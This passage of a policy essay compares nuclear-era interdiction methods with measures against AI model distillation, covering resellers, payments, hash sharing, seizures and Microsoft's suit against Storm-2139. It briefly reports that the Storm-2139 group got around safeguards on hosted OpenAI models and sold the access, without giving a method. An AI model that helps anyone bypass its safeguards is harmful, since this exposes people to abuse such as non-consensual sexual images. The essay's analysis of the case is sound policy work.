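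The definition could also be too narrow. It describes unauthorised querying, so a laboratory that only buys a transfer station's logs might escape it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none on 22 April. On 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. Both bills lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

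China has to reconcile controls with its support for open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for openness and sharing, but also, in the same speech, for "security and controllability". On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

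| Measure | Closed weights sent abroad | Published weights | Queries to a hosted model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Licence above 10²⁶ training operations | Exempt | Not covered | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence for two models | Neither model was published | Licence for every foreign person | Withdrawn after 18 days |
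| Remote Access Security Act | No new control | No new control | Commerce Department could regulate them | Passed the House; no Senate vote reported |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | No new licence | Not covered | Sanctions for unauthorised extraction | Approved in committee; no House vote reported |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Covers restricted models | Exempt if already public | Not covered | Draft, with advance registration |

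The Chinese draft does not cover the transaction Lutnick tried to control. Neither government restricts weights that are already published, so if a developer in either country releases a model before anyone restricts it, the other country's export rules can do little about it.

### The precedent of encryption

The United States has tried to control information before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition. PGP, Phil Zimmermann's free email encryption program, spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Federal investigators spent about three years investigating whether he had exported it, and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. In 1994 the State Department ruled that an engineer, Phil Karn, could freely export a book containing encryption source code but needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk.

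The rules also weakened the encryption in legal exports. American companies could generally sell foreigners web browsers with only 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Foreign competitors could sell products with stronger encryption. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits.

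Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, lists encryption, copied music and the source code of the Unix operating system as things that people tried and failed to control. AT&T let universities see the Unix code under severe restrictions, which he says people largely ignored, and the freely published Linux later made the secret worth little. He expects the same to happen with model weights and thinks the winners will be those who publish most and improve fastest.

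These precedents are most convincing for weights that are already public. A competent programmer in any country could implement a published encryption method, whereas only a few companies can train a leading model. Muffett is also more concerned with who wins a market than with whether a delay makes people safer. Even the encryption controls may have achieved some of what intelligence agencies wanted. Most private email remained unencrypted throughout the 1990s, though probably as much because encryption was inconvenient as because of the law.

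The encryption disputes also raised a First Amendment objection to export controls. Two federal appeals courts treated source code as protected speech, although one later withdrew its opinion. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but people don't read model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

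### Do restrictions push users elsewhere?

A 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, which Gomes cites, gives some support to the warning that bans push users into unmonitored channels. Of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. The survey shows that people get around bans at work, where an employer can discipline them. It is weaker evidence about export law, which affects whole countries and can leave users with no legal version of a product.

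The June order is closer evidence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual compensation. The two British researchers advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so if governments follow this advice, an order meant to keep American technology from China could help Chinese developers find customers, and American providers would see less of what those customers do.

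But many American companies choose Chinese models without being pushed by export restrictions. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes this to the models' price, the freedom to adapt them and performance close to the best. Restrictions would add to this existing shift, so a rise in the use of Chinese models after June would not by itself prove that the order caused it. Comparing countries that lost access with American firms that soon regained it would be more informative.

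### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Hardware is the most obvious chokepoint. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud regions, of which only 30 offer GPUs in those regions. A licence rule for chips or chip rental therefore has to cover fairly few companies. It would do more to hinder a buyer who wants to train a successor model than one who needs only a server or two.

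Governments can have access to a hosted model cut off remotely, which they could never do with centrifuges. Anthropic's shutdown cut off users worldwide, whereas Libya's parts had to be shipped back in crates after years of negotiation. The shutdown was indiscriminate because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. With reliable identity checks, a provider could exclude a few named buyers and keep serving everyone else, much as officials use a catch-all control against a particular end user. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail, but it too regards companies that provide access as often the best placed to act. This approach works only with hosts that a government can reach, which excludes a Chinese company serving a Chinese model.

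A control on unreleased weights would mostly bind companies that already obey the law, for example when they copy a model to a foreign data centre or give foreign staff access to it. Thieves won't apply for a licence, but the control would give prosecutors another charge to bring against them. In the Ding case, prosecutors failed to prove that he had meant to benefit a foreign government when he took the files. A criminal export conviction would instead require proof that the person wilfully sent controlled technology abroad without a licence.

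The best closed models still had an advantage to protect in July 2026, when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help.

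That lead may not last long. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, that American model had seemed too dangerous for general release. Software companies can repair many flaws in five months if they can use the stronger model to find them first. The June order cut off their access to Mythos 5 as well, and when access began to return two weeks later, it went first to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

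## Interdiction methods and their equivalents for the trade in models

The June order kept illicit buyers away from Anthropic's models only by shutting out everyone else. Governments mostly used narrower methods against nuclear and missile procurement. They collected tips from suppliers, ran undercover deals, spoiled parts, blocked payments, searched ships and offered rewards for fugitives. Each method relied on some feature of that trade that the trade in models may or may not share.

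| Method | What made it work | Nearest equivalent for models | Does the condition still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from suppliers | Few makers, who see each order | Developers share signs of abuse | Largely, but law and rivalry get in the way |
| Informants and undercover deals | Talkative associates; a suspect who travels | Test purchases from resellers | Yes for finding accounts, rarely for arrests |
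| Faulty parts | A known buyer who cannot easily check the goods | Altered answers | In part; buyers can check many answers |
| Blocked payments | Large sums in dollars | Action against resellers' cards and accounts | Weakly; the sums are small and often in yuan |
| Seizure in transit | A cargo within some state's reach | Seizure of websites and servers | No for files, yes for services and chips |
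| Rewards and indictments | Someone able and willing to hand over the suspect | Naming companies | Weakly for resellers, better for large firms |

### Warnings from suppliers

German and British officials have long visited manufacturers to explain which orders should worry them. Leybold had supplied several secret nuclear programmes, but in the early 1990s, after inspectors found its equipment in Iraq, it adopted a policy of putting non-proliferation ahead of sales. It later passed suspicious enquiries to the German authorities.

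Suppliers often discover a customer's links to proliferation only after they have shipped goods. C4ADS and the Asan Institute's *In China's Shadow* mentions a British company that learned in April 2013 that one of its customers had links to Iran's nuclear programme. The company had been selling the customer aluminium oxide, which protects centrifuge parts from corrosion. It stopped the sales at once but could not recover what it had already sent.

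A refusal may also just send the buyer elsewhere. In June 2003 Humayun Khan, a dealer in Islamabad unrelated to A.Q. Khan, asked Asher Karni, an electronics trader in Cape Town, for triggered spark gaps, very fast electrical switches that hospitals use to break up kidney stones and that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. Karni tried the French sales representative of the American manufacturer, PerkinElmer, who told him that he needed a US licence and would have to certify that the switches would stay in South Africa. Karni dropped the order. Humayun Khan persuaded him to go ahead, and he placed it through a broker in New Jersey, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005). The representative had asked the right questions, but the second order could still have gone through if nobody had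 connected it with the first.

AI developers are in some ways better placed than PerkinElmer, because there are only a few leading ones and each can read its direct customers' requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to look for subscriptions that generate far more traffic than their price suggests, new accounts that run at their limit from the start, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. A legitimate small firm rushing to meet a deadline could also show all three signs.

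The agencies also describe buyers who behave much as Karni did, but faster, because their software automatically switches to another provider or route when a developer blocks one. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud companies and routing services to compare the activity they see.

Two areas of American law slow this down. Antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing on which customers to refuse. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. CNAS thinks the antitrust problem is fairly easy to solve, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that companies could share cyber threat information, which is technical and unrelated to prices, if the sharing was properly designed. A similar statement could cover distillation.

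The Stored Communications Act is a harder obstacle to companies warning each other. An exception lets a provider disclose some information to protect its own rights or property, but a company that warns a rival may mostly be protecting the rival's rights or property. CNAS considers the scope of the exception unsettled, and official guidance could clarify it but not extend it.

CNAS suggests that developers could exchange hashes of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Two companies can compare codes and discover that they hold the same file without showing it to each other. Technology companies already exchange hashes of terrorist images and videos.

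Distillation prompts are harder to match this way than videos, however. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, and a campaign may send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. Developers would need hashes that stay similar when the texts are similar, or would have to remove the variable parts before hashing. A hash that reveals similarity also reveals more about the customer's text, and anyone who can guess a short prompt can compute its hash and check the guess. Sharing hashes would protect privacy better than sharing conversations, but not fully.

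Some sharing has begun through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In June 2026 CNAS noted that xAI was not a member and recommended admitting commercial routing services such as OpenRouter for this purpose. These services know who their customers are, which the companies that host the models often do not. They also have a reason to cooperate, because they need continued access to American models. Developers could make that access conditional on answering questions about suspicious traffic.

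### Informants and test purchases

American agents learned of Karni's second order from an anonymous source in July 2003. According to Fox News, the source was in South Africa and supplied shipping details and copies of Karni's correspondence. In October the agents followed a first batch of 66 switches from the United States to Cape Town, then through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. On 11 December American agents searched the New Jersey broker's offices while South African police searched Karni's.

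Agents arrested Karni when he flew into Denver on New Year's Day 2004. He pleaded guilty and cooperated, and the judge gave him 36 months in prison instead of the 87 to 108 that sentencing guidelines indicated. His information was most useful against people in Pakistan, but the case slowed there. Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) reports that American investigators had been unable to go to Pakistan to interview Khan. A grand jury indicted Khan in April 2005.

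In other cases the seller was a federal agent. ICE's *Hong Kong man sentenced for attempting to buy sensitive technology for China* reports that See Kee Chin paid undercover agents $85,000 in Seattle for ten accelerometers, which measure changes in motion and can help to guide missiles. He had talked of hiding them in children's toys. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a man named Ali sent an agent nearly $25,000 for devices and came to Seattle in April 2016 to collect them, already holding a ticket to Hong Kong. Both men had to come in person because they wanted to carry the goods away.

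Neither the customers nor the operator of a transfer station have to appear in person, but an undercover purchase can still reveal the operator's accounts, because the operator has to pass each customer's prompt to the model. An investigator for the developer could buy a few dollars' worth of access from the station, send a question containing a unique string of characters, and search the developer's records for that string. The account that sent it belongs to the operator or to someone whose login the operator is using.

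Suppose a reseller spreads requests at random over *N* accounts. After *k* test questions, the investigator will have found on average about

*N* × (1 − e^(−*k*/*N*))

of them. To find 90 per cent takes about 2.3 questions per account. For a network of 20,000 accounts, the size of the largest that Anthropic described, that means some 46,000 questions. At 1,000 tokens each and the official price of $10 per million tokens used earlier, they would cost $460, and the reseller's discount would make them cheaper still. Replacing the 18,000 exposed accounts would cost the operator $540,000 if each needed a false identity at the invented price of $30.

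Real operators would make this harder. They could assign each customer to only a few accounts, so that the investigator would need many customer identities, or refuse new customers who ask strange questions. Many accounts come from free trials or theft and cost far less than $30. Where requests pass through Amazon's cloud, the developer would need Amazon's help to search for the string. But academics have already bought from these services without difficulty to test them, and a shop that serves the general public can hardly investigate every buyer.

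Informants will probably be less useful than they were against Karni, because participants in the resale trade know little about one another. A supplier of phone numbers, for example, may not know who trained a model on the answers.

### Faulty goods and altered answers

The 66 switches that reached Pakistan did not work because PerkinElmer had disabled them at the agents' request before they left. The agents could therefore let the shipment continue and see where it went without giving the buyer anything useful. This avoided much of the difficulty that British and American services faced while they watched the Libyan order, when every month of surveillance meant more real deliveries.

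The NSA, CISA and FBI propose a similar approach for countering distillation. They advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the stolen material is worth less. If this works, a developer can keep a suspicious account open and study it without giving away good training data.

The method worked against Karni's customer partly because the agents knew about one specific order and PerkinElmer altered only that batch, so no hospital received a disabled switch. A developer usually has only a suspicion about an account. If the developer altered answers for everyone flagged in the earlier million-account example, more than four in five of those receiving worse answers would be innocent. An innocent programmer might spend days looking for a fault that the developer had planted.

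Even a correctly identified reseller passes on requests from students and professors along with those from laboratories. The students and professors are breaking the developer's rules, but a subtly wrong answer about a drug dose could harm someone who has nothing to do with distillation.

Buyers can also check for tampering, as the agencies say the accused companies already do. A buyer can run a program to see whether it works, or send the same mathematical problem through several accounts and compare the answers. If a developer spoils 5 per cent of the answers and the buyer can recognise a spoiled one, 45 checks give the buyer a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Spoiling fewer answers makes discovery less likely but also does less damage to the training data. Tampering might work better on essays and advice, which are harder to check than code, but the accused companies seem to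 want code and reasoning most.

Altered answers could have the useful side effect of making laboratories distrust their resellers. Resellers already swap models and cut corners, so a laboratory that receives poor answers can't easily tell whether the developer or the reseller is to blame. Mutual suspicion also hurt Khan's business. But a developer that secretly gives wrong answers gives honest customers reason to suspect that any mistake its model makes is deliberate. Withholding information, as Anthropic does when it shows customers only a summary of Fable's reasoning, does less damage because customers know about it and nobody receives a deliberate error.

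### Payments and brokers

The best documented example of financial pressure on a broker is Dandong Hongxiang, a Chinese trading company that paid suppliers on behalf of a sanctioned North Korean bank. In a December 2009 deal described in a U.S. Department of Justice complaint, the company agreed to be the third-party payer for a $6.85 million purchase of refined sugar.

American prosecutors could reach a deal between China and North Korea because a Chinese bank that handles dollars usually settles large transfers through an account at an American bank, known as a correspondent account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies* (2016) announced charges against a Chinese company, its owner Ma Xiaohong and three executives. Prosecutors also asked a court to confiscate the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts, and the Treasury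 imposed sanctions the same day.

C4ADS and the Asan Institute found much of this network using public records. They started with 39 ships linked to North Korea, then added the companies that owned them, those companies' directors, and the directors' other ships and companies. This gave them 562 names, and one ship led them to Ma.

Ma never stood trial, but the Los Angeles Times article *To make North Korean sanctions stick, the 'gloves are off'* reports that the American charges effectively closed her operation, which had once handled an estimated fifth of North Korea's trade with China. The charges may not have been the only cause. Time reported that China had opened its own investigation of the company in September 2016, which might have ended its business even without the American case. North Korea may also have moved the trade to other firms.

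Payments for model access are much harder to follow. Feldman notes that resellers in Beijing take yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so their customers' money need not pass through an American bank. The reseller still has to obtain accounts abroad, and anyone who pays the developer's price needs a foreign card or something similar. A developer or card company may notice the same card paying for many accounts, but resellers can avoid this by using free trials or stolen cards.

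The payments are also small. The cost estimated earlier for the alleged Alibaba campaign comes to roughly $110 to $290 for each of about 25,000 accounts. A charge of that size looks like an ordinary subscription, whereas a bank could reasonably question a $6.85 million sugar contract from a company on the North Korean border.

CNAS recommends that the Treasury warn banks about transfer stations and that the Commerce Department put resellers on its Entity List. It acknowledges that listing a reseller might not stop an American host from answering the reseller's requests, because the department does not treat a hosted model's answers as a controlled item. CNAS therefore asks for a presidential order that would ban providing such services to designated firms. The order would apply to resellers first, and Chinese developers would face full financial sanctions only if they carried on.

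The North Korean experience supports starting with intermediaries. C4ADS and the Asan Institute cite a 2014 study by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, which found that 91 per cent of American sanctions designations over North Korea were for targets inside the country. But 74 per cent of the 161 people and organisations the study linked to evasion were in other countries, where banks and police could act against them. Transfer stations are abroad too, though an operator who loses one company can open another within days. CNAS suggests asking American hosts to look for new resellers that share servers, staff or payment channels with a listed one. Investigators used the same kind of links to repeatedly find North Korea's shipping managers behind new companies.

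### Seizure in transit

The Proliferation Security Initiative is the main arrangement for stopping weapons-related cargo in transit. President George W. Bush announced it in May 2003, and more than 100 states have endorsed it. They promise to share information and to use their own laws to search suspicious ships, aircraft and vehicles. The initiative is not a treaty and creates no new right to board a foreign ship on the high seas, which normally requires consent from the country where the ship is registered.

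Two North Korean shipments show why it helps to intercept cargo where a cooperative government has control. In 2011 the destroyer USS McCampbell intercepted the MV Light on its way to Myanmar, allegedly with missile components. The Americans prepared to board but decided not to risk a confrontation. The ship eventually turned back, so its cargo did not arrive on that voyage, but no outsider confirmed what it was. In 2013 the Chong Chon Gang entered the Panama Canal, where Panama could search it under its own authority. Its officials found 25 containers of military equipment, including two fighter jets, under bags of sugar. The BBC China was also under a cooperative government's control when officials unloaded its cargo in an Italian port.

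A model file rarely passes through a chokepoint like the Panama Canal. It can travel encrypted, in pieces and by several routes, and an internet company carrying it cannot distinguish it from a film or a backup. Even if a transfer is blocked, the sender still has the original. Officials could seize a drive at an airport, but a thief with a fast connection does not need to carry one. The best equivalent of the canal is the developer's own network, where the developer can limit outgoing data before the file leaves.

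Governments can still seize what sellers need to serve customers. In summer 2026, Uren reports, police from several countries and a group of security companies acted against two malicious programs, Amadey and StealC. The wider operation took down 326 servers and 142 web domains. StealC steals passwords, which can include logins to AI services, so such operations could reduce the supply of logins to resellers. Chips still move as ordinary cargo, and customs officers can stop them once they know which shipments to inspect.

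### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft has made the clearest use of these methods against the AI trade so far, against a group it calls Storm-2139. The group collected access keys that customers had carelessly left exposed online, used them to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, got around the safeguards, and sold the resulting access with instructions. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into tool writers, suppliers and users.

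In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unnamed people. The docket in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists it as a trademark case, so Microsoft did not have to wait for a prosecutor. The court let it seize a website that the group depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants and said it had traced two more members to Illinois and Florida, but it withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad.

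The seizure also produced informants. After the court unsealed the papers in January, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One claimed that a rival's proxy had more than 3,500 users. The informants were frightened and had reasons to exaggerate, but they supplied names, websites and chat servers that Microsoft might otherwise have taken months to find. Other suspected members posted the lawyers' photographs and personal details online.

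Microsoft calls this evidence of a powerful deterrent. The emails show that the members feared exposure, but Microsoft gave no figures for stolen keys or illicit images before and after the seizure, and there is no public sign of a final judgment. The group may have broken up, or its members may be doing the same thing under other names. CNAS cites the case as an example of how far such networks spread and how limited enforcement is.

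The suit worked as well as it did because the group relied on a website within an American court's reach and because its members knew enough about each other to inform on one another. A court could seize less from a transfer station with servers in Asia and customers on Chinese marketplaces. Finding and cancelling exposed keys before thieves found them would not have required a court, and might have prevented more abuse than suing the thieves.

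### Brokers out of reach

Li Fangwei, usually known as Karl Lee, sold Iran's missile programme gyroscopes, special steel and graphite from China, where American police could not arrest him. The United States instead put his company LIMMT on its sanctions list in 2006 and Lee himself in 2009, when a New York prosecutor also charged him with 118 offences. In April 2014 it unsealed federal charges and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest, which The Diplomat (2014) called unprecedented in this field.

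Lee responded to the sanctions by setting up front companies. Many used LIMMT's address or a slight variation of it, yet the companies made more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars between 2006 and 2014, worth about $8.5 million in total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The average was around $50,000. American officials eventually seized $6.9 million. They could not seize the money in China, so they took an equal amount from the correspondent accounts of the Chinese banks that held it. This gave the banks good reason to recover the loss from their customer.

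The trade seems to have survived all this. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes an indictment that accuses one of Lee's associates of supplying Iran, until September 2022, with graphite suitable for rocket nozzles from a company in Lee's network that had been under American sanctions since 2014. A German documentary found circumstantial evidence that China had jailed Lee in about 2019. If it did, the reason is not publicly known. By then his younger brother was managing the company and owned 76 per cent of it, and with a factory and a customer the business could continue without Lee.

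Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Lee faced up to 30 years in prison on just one count, but his chance of being punished was close to zero as long as he stayed in China and the authorities there took no action against him. The same is true of most operators of transfer stations, who are harder to identify than he was and face little pressure at home.

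Large AI companies have more to lose. The agencies' September advisory named six of them, and at least some have foreign investors, overseas customers or American operations. Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. The fall in Alibaba's share price after Anthropic accused it was a far heavier penalty than a fine on a reseller, though Alibaba could regard the fall as temporary.

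The American government has been reluctant to go further. Uren cites a mid-June Reuters report that the government had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List but held back to avoid a new dispute with Beijing. He concludes that Washington lacks the leverage to change much and that the resale market will adapt to anything short of a complete ban. He may be right about the market, which has many small sellers. It is less clear that he is right about six named companies, because the government has so far chosen not to use most of its leverage.

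### Who bears the cost of mistakes

Nuclear suppliers sometimes lost sales because of unfounded suspicions. If AI developers shared a blacklist, one mistaken warning could cut a customer off from every leading model at once.

Suppose that five developers share warnings, that every customer uses all five, and that each developer wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers and catches half of the illicit ones. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough for all five to ban a customer, the system catches 97 per cent of the illicit customers but also bans 4.9 per cent of the honest ones. If a ban requires flags from two developers, it still catches 81 per cent and bans only about 0.1 per cent of the honest customers. Developers would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. A two-flag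 rule would also miss a distiller who used only one model. It would still be the better rule for a shared blacklist, because a single developer could act on its own suspicion before a second one flagged the customer.

This is more delicate because developers compete with the companies they accuse, and some of their customers are building products that compete with theirs. A developer could describe a start-up's heavy but permitted use as distillation, and other developers might readily believe it. PerkinElmer was not competing with Karni when it agreed to help the agents, but a developer can benefit commercially from issuing a warning about a rival. An outside body that checks warnings and hears appeals would reduce this risk, though it would slow the response to a campaign that can move to new accounts in a day.

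Government accusations carry more weight and can do more damage. The September advisory contained errors and did not include the underlying records, so a company that did only part of what the agencies allege has no obvious way to correct the false allegations. CNAS wants the NSA to tell developers privately who is behind particular accounts. This would give developers better information than traffic patterns, but a customer who lost access because of secret intelligence would find it even harder to object.

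### Cases without a success rate

Karni's case was only a partial success. The switches were useless and he went to prison, but the same court papers show that he had already sent a controlled oscilloscope, an instrument useful in testing nuclear weapons, to Pakistan before the tip in July 2003. He diverted two more in August, after agents had begun investigating him. The public knows about these shipments because investigators searched his office. There is no such record of other traders' shipments that nobody looked for.

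Agencies and companies also choose what to announce. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) says the company has filed around 40 cases against criminal and state-backed hackers since 2008, with the aim of raising the cost of cybercrime. That number measures effort, and published cases don't show what share of attempts were stopped. Twenty successful interdictions could be out of 25 smuggling attempts or out of 2,000.

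Developers could do better than this by staging a known number of attempts themselves. CNAS suggests that they jointly fund friendly attacks on their own systems. If testers opened 100 accounts and behaved like distillers, and the developer found 60 within a month, its detection rate against those methods would be about 60 per cent, give or take ten points. Hired testers may, however, be less inventive than a laboratory trying to finish a model. Developers could also immediately close a random half of the accounts they suspect, close the rest a month later, and compare how quickly the operators replaced them and whether resale prices rose. The delay would let some distillers collect another month of answers.
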